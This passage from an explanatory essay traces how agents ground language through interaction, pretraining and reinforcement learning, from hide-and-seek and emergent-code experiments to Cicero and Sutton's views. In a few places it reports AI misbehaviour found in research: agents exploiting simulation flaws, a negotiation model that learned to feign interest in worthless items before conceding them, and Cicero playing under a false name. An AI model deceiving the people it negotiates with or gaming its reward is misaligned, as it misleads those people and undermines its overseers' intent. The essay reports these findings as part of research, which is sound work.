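Competition also directed the agents towards useful behaviour better than a reward for novelty did. Baker and colleagues trained other agents with a reward for reaching situations they had rarely been in. These agents moved boxes around when only the boxes' positions counted as part of the situation, but moved them far less when everything that the hide-and-seek agents observe counted. Somebody had to decide which kinds of novelty mattered for the novelty reward to work, whereas the hiders had a reason to move boxes because they needed to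 hide from the seekers.

But opponents alone were not enough. In arenas with randomly placed walls, even one hider and one seeker went through all six strategies. Without walls, three of the four versions the team tried stopped at two strategies. Baker and colleagues also think six is probably the limit in this arena. The problem problem therefore returns later, because somebody has to supply new objects and spaces once the agents have exhausted the old ones.

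Some of what the agents learned worked only because of flaws in the simulation. Besides the surfing, hiders ran away from the arena behind a shield of boxes, and agents exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics. OpenAI's post about the experiment, *emergent tool use*, describes such exploits as quite common when people build environments. A seeker that learned to surf has excellent functional grounding in this arena, but what it learned is false of real boxes.

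### What carried over to other tasks

The six strategies look like signs of general skill with objects. To test this, Baker and colleagues gave the agents five new tasks with the same controls and kinds of object. They compared these agents with others that had been trained to seek novelty or had no earlier training.

In one task, an agent had to find and lock a box and then return to its starting point. In another, it had to work out the order in which it could lock four boxes. The third and fourth tasks were to put boxes on marked sites and to build a shelter around a cylinder. The fifth tested whether an agent keeps track of things it can no longer see. The agent watched six boxes move left or right behind walls, and the team then trained a small additional network to read from the agent's memory how many had gone each way.

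The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both comparison groups on three of the five tasks: the two with locks and the one with marked sites. They did slightly worse than the novelty-trained agents at counting hidden boxes. The most telling result came from building a shelter, which is close to what hiders do in every game. On that task, the hide-and-seek agents took slightly longer than agents trained from scratch to reach the same final score.

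Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills are too entangled within the network for further training to reuse them easily. On this account, the gains came from useful ways of representing a scene, not from the skills themselves.

They also tested agents from each stage of the arms race. Agents from the sixth stage did 20% better than agents from the first at locking a box and returning, which suggests that memory had improved. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, before any had used a tool, did about as well as later ones, so hundreds of millions of games with forts, ramps and locks had made no clear difference to how well agents built other things.

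The agents in XLand also trained with other players, but their training helped them much more on new tasks than it helped the hide-and-seek agents. This may be because XLand varied the goals as well as the opponents, while the goal in hide-and-seek never changed. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine's report whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to help them handle situations they have never experienced, as people and higher animals can. The transfer tests mostly show agents fitted to one niche.

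### Inventing a language

Other agents can also provide a reason to communicate, which objects alone cannot. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, argued that a system that imitates examples of human language learns its patterns but not what language is for. They hold that an agent understands language when it can use language, along with other means, to achieve goals in its environment, a view close to functional grounding.

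Their agents move around a flat simulated world with coloured landmarks. Each agent has a private goal, which may be for *another* agent to go to a certain landmark or look at it. All agents share one reward, so an agent benefits from telling the other agent about that goal. At every time step, an agent can send one of 20 symbols, which have no meaning at the start. Each agent sees the world from its own randomly rotated point of view, so a symbol for "top" or "left" would not be useful.

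Mordatch and Abbeel wanted the language to be compositional, which means that it builds messages out of parts with their own meanings, as "go" and "green" combine in "go to green". The alternative is a holistic code, with a separate symbol for each complete message. They therefore added a term to the reward that favours a small vocabulary. It treats symbol *k* as having the probability

$$p(c_k)=\frac{n_k}{\alpha+n-1}$$

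where *n* is the number of symbols sent so far, *n*ₖ is how many of them were symbol *k*, and α is a setting that governs how readily new symbols appear. Each symbol an agent sends adds the logarithm of its probability to the reward. Suppose that α is 1 and the agents have sent 1,000 symbols. Sending one that accounts for 500 of them costs about 0.7, while sending one that accounts for only 10 costs about 4.6. Popular symbols become more popular and rare ones die out. The agents also earned a reward for predicting one another's goals, which encouraged clear messages.

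The agents developed separate symbols for the landmark colours, the types of action and, in groups of three, the colours of the agents. Physical circumstances influenced how the agents used these symbols. They usually sent the symbol for "go to" first, because the listener could then start moving towards the middle of the landmarks before it knew which one to choose. When there was only one landmark or one type of action, they developed no symbol for it. If two landmarks had the same colour, which never happened in training, the listener went to the point halfway between them.

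When Mordatch and Abbeel prevented agents from using symbols but let them see each other, some agents directed another to the right landmark by looking at it, and others led the way there. When an agent could neither see nor receive symbols, another agent pushed it to the landmark.

This is a basic kind of communicative grounding, since the listener takes a symbol to mean what the sender needed it to mean. However, all the agents run the same policy, so each is in effect talking to a copy of itself. The agents also had more help in learning than ordinary trial and error provides, because Mordatch and Abbeel made the whole simulation differentiable and could calculate how a small change in any message or movement would affect the reward.

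### Why the codes rarely resemble human language

Without such pressures, agents often find a code that works but has little in common with human language. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) showed this with a guessing game. The game has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. The answerer sees an object, and the questioner, which can't see it, is told which two attributes to find out, such as shape and colour. After two questions and two answers, the questioner guesses. Both agents get +1 if both attributes are right and −10 otherwise.

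Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. In all three versions of the game, the agents played perfectly on the training objects, so the versions differed in how the agents handled new ones.

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols. A new combination of colour, shape and style had no assigned pair, and the agents got only 25.6% of the new objects right.

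Kottur and colleagues then allowed three symbols for questions, one per attribute, and twelve for answers, one per attribute value. This vocabulary is the right size for a compositional language, but none developed. The questioner used its first symbol to convey the whole task. The answerer used its two symbols together to identify one of the 16 possible pairs of values, and the second symbol had no meaning without the first. Success on new objects rose only to 38.5%.

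A compositional language finally appeared when the answerer had only four symbols and no memory of the previous round. It could no longer tell the first question from the second, so its answer to a given question had to mean the same thing in either round. One question symbol came to stand for shape, another for colour and another for style. One answer symbol meant "blue" after the colour question and "triangle" after the shape question. The agents now got 74.4% of the new objects right.

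In training, then, a compositional language and a codebook both earned the maximum reward. Compositional language was one of several optimal policies, and the agents had no reason to find it before the others. *Intrinsically Motivated Compositional Language Emergence* (2020) likewise cites evidence that agents settle on a holistic code more easily. Mordatch and Abbeel's result is consistent with this, since they too penalised large vocabularies and trained their agents on a variety of situations.

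Teaching is another source of pressure on agents' languages. In *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020), agents pass their language on to new learners over generations, which favours compositional languages because learners pick them up faster. This gives some support to Leibo and colleagues' emphasis on culture, but the agents still develop their own languages rather than learning a human one.

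### Drifting away from English

An obvious remedy is to start with human language and use interaction only to improve how agents use it. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook tried this with negotiation in *Deal or No Deal* (2017). Two agents divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each agent has its own private values for the items, which add up to 10 points. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. The model first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, and then was trained with reinforcement learning by negotiating against another copy of itself.

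When Lewis and colleagues updated both agents, the language diverged from English. The reward depended only on the deal, so any wording that both agents handled the same way worked as well as English. They therefore froze the partner after its imitation training and added one round of imitating people after every four reward updates. Some drift remained. The model's perplexity on people's messages, a measure of how badly it predicts them, rose from 5.47 to 5.86, although they note that this may partly reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

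Freezing the partner preserved the language but made the partner a fixed environment again, and the model learned that partner's habits more than it learned to negotiate. Training with rewards raised its average score against the frozen partner from 5.4 points to 7.1. Against people, its average fell from 4.7 to 4.3, because the share of negotiations that ended in a deal dropped from about 77% to 67%. Models trained for reward tended to repeat the same demand in different words. The frozen partner often gave in to this, while people preferred to walk away with nothing.

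The strongest version also planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue. It outscored the people it bargained with, 4.6 to 4.2, but reached a deal in only 57% of negotiations. It had learned to fake interest in items that were worthless to it and then concede them.

Later work has found the same tension in other settings. In *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025), agents first learn a human system of word meanings from examples and then communicate for reward. The meanings moved sharply away from the human ones in every version of the experiment. Drift can also occur without a second agent. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) discusses DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that came to mix English and Chinese as it learned to reason through reinforcement learning. A penalty for mixing made its reasoning more readable but reduced its performance. The paper also proves, under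 its assumptions, that limiting drift lowers expected reward.

Mordatch and Abbeel's agents have the opposite problem from Harnad's learner, who has a dictionary full of words but no connection to things. The agents' symbols are connected to landmarks and movements, but not to anyone else's words. Mordatch and Abbeel could label one symbol "green" because they had watched how the agents used it, but the agents still don't have the English word, which people also apply to unripe fruit, inexperienced workers and political parties. The codes are also weak evidence about how human words get their meaning, since the features that most resemble human language appeared under limits that the researchers had chosen. Mordatch and Abbeel proposed exposing agents to human language next, which raises the question of whether that exposure should come before or after the interaction.

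## The view that language has to come first

In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, published two years before Mordatch and Abbeel's experiment, Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015) of Facebook proposed teaching a machine to communicate in human language before teaching it anything else. They argued that people would need a way to tell the machine what to do, and that a machine that could read would have access to most of what people know, from mathematics treatises to cookbooks.

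They planned to teach it in a simulated world made entirely of text, like an old adventure game, and they compared this world to a kindergarten. The paper explains how they would teach the machine, but they had no design for the machine itself.

### A kindergarten made of text

The pupil, called the Learner, starts knowing nothing. Its only input is one stream of bits, and its only output is another. Two scripted programs send it messages. The Teacher sets tasks in simple English and gives rewards of +1 or −1. The Environment is a grid of cells with walls, water and objects such as apples and pears. It carries out a few exactly worded commands and reports what happened.

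The Teacher first rewards the Learner for repeating single characters, then words. Next it tells the Learner to send the command "I move" to the Environment. The Learner at first outputs what Mikolov and colleagues call "character soup", and earns nothing until the right command appears somewhere in it. In later lessons, the Learner gets no reward until it has actually moved, even if it sends the right command and a wall blocks the way, so it has to track what its words do.

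When the Teacher says "pick an object", the Learner finds that the Environment doesn't accept the word "object". The Learner tries the name of everything it has met until "pear" works, and eventually learns that looking around first is quicker. The Teacher also names longer routines. After the Learner has moved twice on instruction, the Teacher says this is called "move two times". Later the Learner learns that asking for directions earns a reward sooner than searching at random.

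These lessons aim at functional grounding, because a word helps the Learner only through its effect in the grid. They also teach language through interaction. Mikolov was already well known for word2vec, a program that learns vectors for words by predicting which words occur near each other, so he knew how much prediction could extract from text. Yet he and his colleagues mentioned learning from large amounts of text only as something the machine could do once it had learned to read. They also considered a model of fixed size with an immense capacity, but preferred one that grows new units as it learns. Developers have since done the opposite on both points, building very large networks of fixed size that learn language by prediction before they interact with anything.

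The plan dealt with sparse rewards through the order of its lessons. A beginner will soon produce a single correct character by chance, and each later lesson is only slightly harder than the one before. But somebody has to write all those lessons, which is again what Leibo and colleagues call the "problem problem". Mikolov and colleagues hoped that the Learner would combine old skills and need less and less coaching. They also admitted that the designers of a toy world might overestimate the importance of arbitrary things that are rare outside it.

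### The missing prior

The case for putting text first became much stronger in hindsight, after researchers had tried going without it. Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, made this case in *The Second Half* in April 2025. Yao divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the prior. For decades researchers worked mostly on the algorithm, until OpenAI turned to environments with projects such as Universe.

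OpenAI's agents learned to play the video game Dota and to control a robotic hand. They never came close to operating a computer or navigating the web, and what they learned in one domain didn't transfer to another. Yao concludes that the agents lacked prior knowledge, and that this knowledge came from predicting text, which has nothing to do with reinforcement learning, so he thinks the field had its priorities in exactly the wrong order.

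Karpathy also thinks that Universe needed a language model first, but he differs from Yao on what the prior consists of. Yao emphasises common sense and knowledge of language. In the October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy separates the knowledge a model picks up in pretraining from the ability it acquires to spot and continue patterns in front of it. He values the ability more, and suspects that the knowledge holds agents back by making them rely on their training data. He would like to remove much of that knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

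This difference matters for grounding. If the prior is mainly knowledge, agents should do well on tasks that people have written a lot about, such as booking flights, and badly on others. If it is mainly an ability to learn, they should also cope with environments that nobody has described. Karpathy himself observed that agents struggle with situations unlike anything on the internet, which suggests that they still relied heavily on knowledge in 2025.

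### How much a mediocre guess is worth

A simple calculation shows why the prior makes such a difference. Suppose that every page of a website has 50 things to click on, and that a task takes five correct clicks in a row. An agent that clicks at random succeeds with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{50}\right)^5=\frac{1}{312{,}500{,}000}$$

Now suppose that a pretrained model gives the correct item a probability of 30% on each page. It is still wrong more often than right, but its chance of making five correct clicks is 0.3⁵, or about one in 412. The model is 15 times as likely as the random agent to get each click right, so it is 15⁵, or about 760,000, times as likely to get all five right.

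A trainer who runs 64 attempts at the task will see at least one success with probability

$$1-(1-0.3^5)^{64}\approx 0.14$$

One task in seven is enough to start with, because a hundred such tasks will include about 14 that produce a success reinforcement learning can build on. Progress then speeds up. If training raises the chance of each correct click from 30% to 40%, the success rate more than quadruples, to about one attempt in 98.

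| Chance of each correct click | Success on a five-click task | Chance that 64 attempts include a success | Success on a 20-click task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (random) | 1 in 312.5 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 10³⁴ |
| 30% | 1 in 412 | 14% | 1 in 29 billion |
| 60% | 1 in 13 | 99% | 1 in 27,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 1.7 | Almost certain | 1 in 8 |

The last column shows the limits of a weak prior. A model that is right 30% of the time can begin to learn five-click tasks but not 20-click ones, so longer tasks need either a better prior or practice on shorter tasks first. Real websites can be easier than the calculation assumes, because they often allow several routes and let a user go back after a mistake. But the calculation also leaves out typing, which makes them harder. Yao points out in *Research Statement* that an agent on the web can type billions of different search queries, while an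 Atari game offers a few dozen actions at most.

### What GPT-2 could do with a text adventure

Yao had tried to supply a prior several years earlier. In the acknowledgements of his Princeton doctoral thesis, *Language Agents* (2024), he remembers telling his future adviser in 2019 that OpenAI's new language model, GPT-2, looked promising and "should just solve text games".

In a text game, the player reads a description and types a command. One scene in *Zork I* is a living room with a trophy case, a large rug and a door that is nailed shut. The best command is "move rug", which uncovers a trapdoor. The game recognises 697 words, which can form more than 200 billion four-word commands, almost all useless, such as "eat troll with egg". A person who has never played the game tries the rug before the nailed door.

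In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) tried to give an agent this kind of sense by training GPT-2 further on transcripts of people playing 590 text games. The resulting model, CALM, read the latest part of a game and proposed 30 commands. A separate network learned from the game's rewards which of the 30 to choose. The team tested this combination on 28 games that were not in the transcripts.

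| Agent | Average share of the maximum score |
|---|---|
| CALM's proposals, choice learned from reward | 9.4% |
| The same without pretraining on general text | 6.8% |
| Earlier agent with hand-written rules | 5.6% |
| CALM's proposals, choice made at random | 1.8% |

CALM reduced billions of commands to 30, and reward was needed to choose well among them. Pretraining on general text helped but was not enough alone. GPT-2 without training on the transcripts produced commands that the games could not parse. So in 2020, a model had to train on transcripts of people playing before its knowledge of English was useful in the games.

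The scores were still very low. The agent scored zero in nine of the 28 games, and two agents that received a list of the valid commands at every step had higher average scores, 10.8% and 13.0%. *Zork I* was still unsolved when Yao finished his thesis.

Yao was more troubled by the lack of transfer. CALM could propose sensible commands in a game it had never seen, but the network that chose among them had to train from scratch for a million steps in every game. *The Second Half* describes this as normal for reinforcement learning but strange, since a person who has played a few such games will play the next one better from the start.

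A follow-up experiment by Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht offers a likely explanation. They replaced every description and command with an arbitrary code, so that "move rug" no longer had anything in common with "move case". An agent trained on reward could still achieve high scores. With enough practice in one game, an agent can learn which code to send in response to each code it receives, without knowing what a rug is. Success in a text game is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands the text, and a policy learned this way is no help in the next game.

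### Thinking as an action

Yao next worked with colleagues at Princeton and Google on ReAct (2022), a method that lets a language model write down a thought before it issues a command. In Yao's example, an agent is cooking and finds that the salt has run out. It writes that the dish should be savoury, that soy sauce could replace the salt and that the soy sauce is in the cabinet to its right. Then it turns right and opens the cabinet.

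The thought changes nothing in the kitchen. It does change the text from which the model chooses its next action. If *o* is everything the agent has observed so far, *z* a possible thought and *a* an action, the probability of the action becomes

$$\pi(a\mid o)=\sum_{z}\pi(z\mid o)\,\pi(a\mid o,z)$$

The sum runs over all the thoughts the model might write. The model may give "Open the cabinet" a low probability when it has only read that the salt is gone, but a high one once it has written that the soy sauce is in the cabinet.

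In the classical theory of reinforcement learning, letting an agent think as well as act looks like a terrible idea. *The Second Half* illustrates the problem with two boxes, one empty and one containing a million dollars. Someone who picks at random can expect to win half a million dollars, but the expected winnings fall to zero if we add an unlimited number of empty boxes. Thoughts are like the empty boxes because they are unlimited and none earns a reward directly, so an agent without a prior would keep trying them forever.

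A pretrained model is in a better position because it was trained on an enormous amount of human reasoning and has learned which thoughts tend to be useful in a given situation. In Yao's analogy, it has opened these empty boxes in many other games, which has prepared it to find the money in this one.

The same idea suggests why thinking should help with transfer. If a reward reinforces only the command "Open chest 3 with key 1", the agent has learned something about one chest in one game. But suppose the agent first reasons, "This dungeon is dangerous, so I need a weapon, and there may be one in a locked chest." If the reward also reinforces the habit of working out what is needed and where such things are usually kept, the agent can use that habit in many games, with the pretrained model supplying the details that fit each new place.

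Yao calls this an intuitive explanation and apologises for not fully making sense of it. The early results support only part of it. ReAct agents did well on a wide range of tasks, but they worked from a few written examples in the prompt, with no training on rewards. Their results show that thoughts help a model act in unfamiliar situations, but not that rewarding thoughts in one environment improves actions in another. As evidence for the second claim, Yao points to later reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek's R1, where one recipe worked for programming, mathematics and operating a computer. Those models also had more data and computing power than their predecessors, so their success is consistent with his account but doesn't isolate the effect of thinking.

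### Human language before self-play

The codes that agents invented did not resemble English, but agents might still be able to invent a language first and learn English afterwards. Much of the research on invented languages assumed that they could. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) compared this order with the reverse in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*.

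The experiments used two games, each with a speaker and a listener. In one, the speaker sees an object with six properties, each with ten possible values, and describes it in six words so that the listener can reconstruct it. The target language in this game is artificial, with a separate word for each value. In the other game, the speaker describes a photograph in English and the listener has to pick it out from ten. The agents could learn from examples of the target language and from playing with each other for reward. The measure of success was how well the listener then understood an expert speaker of the target language.

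In both games, the agents did best when they used all their examples before starting to play. One reason Lowe and colleagues give is that inventing a language is difficult, because a listener has no reason to attend to a babbling speaker, and a speaker has no reason to stop babbling if nobody listens. Another is that the languages that do appear are usually unlike the target, so they help little in learning it.

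The third reason is that even an invented language with exactly the right structure makes the target language harder to learn. Lowe and colleagues constructed ideal languages that differed from the target only in word order and in which word stood for which value. Agents that started from these languages still needed three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy as agents that had begun with the examples.

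A smaller version of the game, with ten words and ten values, shows what goes wrong. Suppose two agents have settled on word 7 for "square", and an example then teaches them that the word for "square" is word 2. They correct word 2, but the example gives them no reason to find a new meaning for word 7. Both words now mean "square", and the value that word 2 used to stand for has no word. If the agents instead learn a few words from examples before they play, this problem is avoided. They can win only if every value has its own word, so playing leads them to assign the remaining words to the remaining values.

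On this account, interaction can help complete a language that agents have partly learned, but it prepares them poorly for learning one. In the photograph game, agents did much better when they kept alternating between imitation and play than when they imitated first and only played afterward. Each round of play usually made their English worse, but the next round of examples left it better than before. Lewis and colleagues had found a similar schedule useful in their negotiation game. Lowe and colleagues used small networks and no pretraining on large amounts of text, so their experiment supports the order that developers now use but doesn't test it at anything like the same scale.

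### A board game that needs conversation

Meta's Cicero (2022) shows what an agent that already has human language can do in a multi-agent environment. Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Players negotiate in private before each turn, then all move at once. Promises are not binding, and a player can rarely win without allies.

An agent seems unlikely to learn to play this game against people through self-play alone. Copies of one agent might well develop a code for proposing alliances, but a human player would not understand it. Meta's team therefore started with a language model pretrained on text from the internet and trained it further on messages from tens of thousands of games between people. A separate part of the program, trained through self-play, chose the moves, with a penalty for straying too far from how people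 play. The language model then wrote messages to fit the planned moves.

Cicero entered an online league under a false name and played 40 games. It scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. The reward from self-play never trained the language model directly, which is one way to prevent the drift that Lewis and colleagues observed. Cicero is a good example of pretraining making an environment usable, but a poor one of interaction grounding a language model, because the model learned about alliances and betrayal from records of human games and reinforcement learning improved a different part of the program.

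### Easy paths and hard paths

If the prior matters so much, researchers may have been wrong to put so much effort into designing environments. Ngo had argued for more attention to environments in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can handle a very wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones unlike those it trained on.

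Ngo's easy paths hypothesis is that training in many different environments would lead to general intelligence. Ngo contrasts this with the hard paths hypothesis, which is that environments that lead to general intelligence are rare, even among complicated ones with many tasks. Training might never find general intelligence even in an environment where it is the best way to succeed, because each small improvement leads towards a narrow trick instead.

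He leans towards hard paths, mainly because of the field's history. Researchers once expected that chess would require general intelligence, and later had similar hopes for Go and StarCraft. Each time they got a program that could play the game and do nothing else.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since it produced general intelligence in an environment that nobody designed for that purpose. Ngo answers that this is very weak evidence, because only creatures with general intelligence can ask how they came to have it. They will always find that their own ancestors' environment was good enough, however rare such environments are. He suggests imagining that other animals could have as many neurons as we do without the extra weight or energy use. He expects that most species would become cleverer at what they already do, but that few would ever develop science, because they live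 alone, cannot handle tools or have little use for language.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected in the comments that a lack of environments was not holding the field back. Nobody had failed at Go for lack of a good simulator. Hundreds more Atari games would not have helped agents that struggled with the existing ones. Universe offered a vast number of tasks and failed anyway. GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2 that OpenAI had released that year, was trained without going through all its training text even once.

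Ngo conceded that the claim was much weaker for the present than for the coming decades. He asked what would happen if researchers suddenly had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times the computing power. If they didn't know what to train on, environments would be the bottleneck after all.

Ngo did change his mind somewhat because of GPT-3, agreeing in the same discussion that it was evidence for "the environment not mattering as much as I thought". Another reader explained why text might be a helpful place to start. Language can evolve only if speakers have something to say and listeners can already make sense of it, and neither is of much use without the other. A model trained on human text skips this problem, which Mordatch and Abbeel's agents and Kottur and colleagues' agents had to solve from nothing. Ngo accepted the point and edited his post. He still doubted that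 GPT-3 could reason, and compared its success with language to Deep Blue's success at chess, though he thought the comparison much weaker evidence.

Each side was right about a different period. Gwern was right about the years before pretraining, when extra environments were useless to agents that couldn't earn a first reward in the ones they had. Once models could earn rewards, good environments became scarce. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build environments in which models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He regards this as a bad sign, because people don't need to practise with every program they might use. If pretraining on text really gave agents a general ability to learn, he suggests, they could pick up such skills on the job. The demand for these environments counts somewhat against the stronger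 claims for pretraining. Pretraining gives a model enough to start learning in an environment, but developers have still found it worthwhile to build the environments one by one.

### Operating a computer in 2026

GPT-6 Astra scored 87% in the *WebHarbor* comparison (2026) on the kind of task Universe failed at, which involves searching, reading and filling in ordinary websites. Karpathy's complaint to Patel in October 2025 that agents "can't do computer use" is therefore out of date.

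If a task takes ten correct steps and a mistake can't be undone, an agent that completes 87% of its tasks must choose correctly about 98.6% of the time at each step, compared with 2% for the random agent in the earlier example.

A success rate this high creates the opposite problem for training. If an agent completes a task 87% of the time, all eight attempts will succeed in about a third of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Universe had plenty of tasks, but no agent could begin to learn from them. Agents can now make a start almost anywhere on the web, so developers need harder tasks to keep them learning.

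## The view that only an agent's own experience grounds it

People still have to build those harder tasks, and the agent that attempts them still starts from what people have written. Richard Sutton and David Silver expect both kinds of dependence on people to hold AI back. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, invented many of the main techniques of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award. Silver, his former student, led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since left to found the company Ineffable Intelligence.

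*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), a chapter for an MIT Press book, divides the field's recent history into eras. In the era of simulation, agents mastered games such as Go and StarCraft but did not progress to open-ended problems without a precise score. In the era of human data, language models became far more versatile by imitating people but lost the ability to discover things for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect the next era to combine these strengths, with agents generating most of their own data by acting and the data continuing to improve as the agents do.

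Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language so that another program can check them. It began with about 100,000 proofs by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with the checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Because it started from human proofs, AlphaProof is an awkward example for anyone who thinks that agents should do without them.

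### Four changes

Silver and Sutton want to change how long agents learn, what they can observe and do, where their rewards come from and how they reason. One of their examples, a health assistant, illustrates all four.

When a user asks a chatbot today how to sleep better, it answers, the episode ends, and little or nothing carries over to the next one. Silver and Sutton's assistant would instead learn from a single stream of experience lasting months or years, and adjust its advice to what had worked for this user. It would talk to the user and also observe their sleep and activity through a wearable device. Its reward would come from measurements such as resting heart rate and hours of sleep, not from an expert's opinion of its advice. Agents in other fields might run code, point a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

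The assistant would also reason with a world model, which learns to predict the effects of the assistant's actions. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, the assistant would predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep. It would then correct the model where later measurements differed from its predictions. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that only imitates human reasoning will inherit human mistakes. An agent trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and it would need observations and experiments to find a better explanation.

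A long stream makes it harder to work out which actions helped. Joining a gym may improve the user's heart rate only after months, and at first it may just make them tired. Sutton's answer is temporal-difference learning, one of the techniques he invented. The agent learns a value function, V, which predicts how much reward is still to come from a given situation. After each step it calculates

$$\delta = r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

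where *s* is the situation before the step, *s′* the situation after it, *r* the reward received in between, and γ a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for a little less. If δ is positive, things are going better than the agent predicted, and it reinforces what it has just done. Suppose that V is 40 for an inactive user and 45 for one who has joined a gym. Even if no measurement has improved yet, δ is close to 5, and the agent reinforces the recommendation months before it pays off. This only works if V is roughly right, and the agent has to learn V from the same stream.

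### Grounded rewards

A grounded reward measures the consequences of an action. Silver and Sutton contrast it with "human prejudgement", in which a person scores the action without seeing what it leads to. An expert who rates a cake recipe after only reading it is prejudging. If someone bakes the cake, eats it and says it was tasty, that report is a grounded reward, even though it also comes from a person. By this definition, the check on FlyUnified's booking records is also a grounded reward, because it depends on what the agent did to the site, though it is grounded only in that site.

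The main argument for grounded rewards is that prejudgement limits what an agent can learn. If the experts underrate a good strategy, training will steer the agent away from it. Sutton admires how AlphaZero gives up pieces for a positional advantage that may not help until much later. A rater who scored each move by the pieces it won would have discouraged these sacrifices, but AlphaZero learned from the results of games.

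The ceiling can also be a protection. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes notes that other researchers at DeepMind, working on a training method called MONA, aim to prevent effective strategies that people don't understand. An expert who has to approve a diet before anyone tries it will reject some dangerous diets as well as some good ones.

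### Sutton's argument about ground truth

Most developers now pretrain a model so that its first attempts are reasonable, then use reinforcement learning to improve on them. Patel put this case to Sutton in a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, and Sutton rejected it.

Sutton argues that an action is right or wrong only in relation to a goal. In reinforcement learning the goal is reward, so the right action is the one that yields the most reward. In his view, a model that predicts text has no such goal because its predictions don't influence which tokens come next. Its outputs are therefore neither right nor wrong, and it has no ground truth to learn. Without a ground truth, its knowledge can't be a prior, because a prior is an initial belief about the truth.

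Patel objected that predicting the next token is a goal. Sutton replied that a real goal has to involve changing the world. That is a reasonable requirement for an agent, but it doesn't imply that pretraining has no ground truth. Sutton himself says that predictions have ground truth because you predict something and then see what happens, which in pretraining is the next token.

He answers that this token shows the model what to say, not how the world will respond. Byrnes describes the same peculiarity of pretraining in more detail. A model that has learned to predict the letter "a" in a certain context will also output "a" in that context, so pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. People don't learn this way, since someone who hears a word still has to work out how to move their mouth to say it. Pretraining therefore does have a ground truth, but it concerns what people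 write. Predicting a sentence is correct if an author wrote it, but saying that sentence may still be a bad way for an agent to reach its goal.

The step from ground truth to priors is weaker. A prior can be tested if there is a ground truth where the agent uses it, even if there was none where the agent acquired it. When a pretrained model tries to book a flight, the site's records supply that ground truth, and the model's first guesses are much better than random clicks. Sutton accepts that people can supply prior knowledge if the agent can then check it against reward, and reinforcement learning on a pretrained model provides that check.

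Patel developed this reply about a week later in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He compares Sutton's objection to telling someone who is pasteurising milk to stop heating it because they want to serve it cold. He thinks the important question is whether a model of what people say helps an agent start learning from outcomes. His evidence is that pretrained models won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning, and that nobody knew how to train a model from scratch to do this.

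Sutton had already conceded part of this point in the interview when he agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He called mathematics a special case because working out what follows from assumptions is computation, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. But the special case is wider than he suggests. Pretrained agents have learned through reinforcement learning to use forms like an airline's, even though nobody can deduce from assumptions whether such a form will accept a certain date.

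Sutton also said that language models are never surprised. Patel pointed out that a model will predict how a user is likely to respond if asked. Sutton agreed, but said that the model won't change if the user responds differently. Patel then described a model that detects halfway through a problem that its approach is wrong and starts again. This changes the text the model is working from but not its weights, so Sutton is right that it has learned nothing lasting. However, that is an argument against freezing the weights after training, and it would apply equally to an agent that had learned everything from experience and was then frozen.

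By 2026 Sutton was putting his view more mildly. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge" and that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". His position had changed less than these remarks suggest, because he had already told Patel that starting with human knowledge is never bad in principle. He objects that it has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers become attached to the knowledge they put in and neglect methods that could learn more. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues this from the history of AI.

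That history also partly supports Patel's view. AlphaGo learned from human games first and still became better than any human player. AlphaZero surpassed it without human games, but also used much more computing power. Patel expects that the best systems will eventually need no human data, but that the first ones to reach general intelligence probably will need it. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, says in the same 2026 interview that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, and that the big disagreement is over whether models keep learning afterwards.

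### Squirrels, zebras and seal hunters

Sutton models intelligence on animals. Nobody shows a baby how to move its eyes, and a squirrel learns to get into a bird feeder without any examples of the correct muscle movements. He thinks understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language only a thin layer on top. Even hearing the word "Paris" doesn't tell a child which movements to make to say it. Javed points out that if he moved his mouth and tongue exactly as Sutton does, he would make a different sound.

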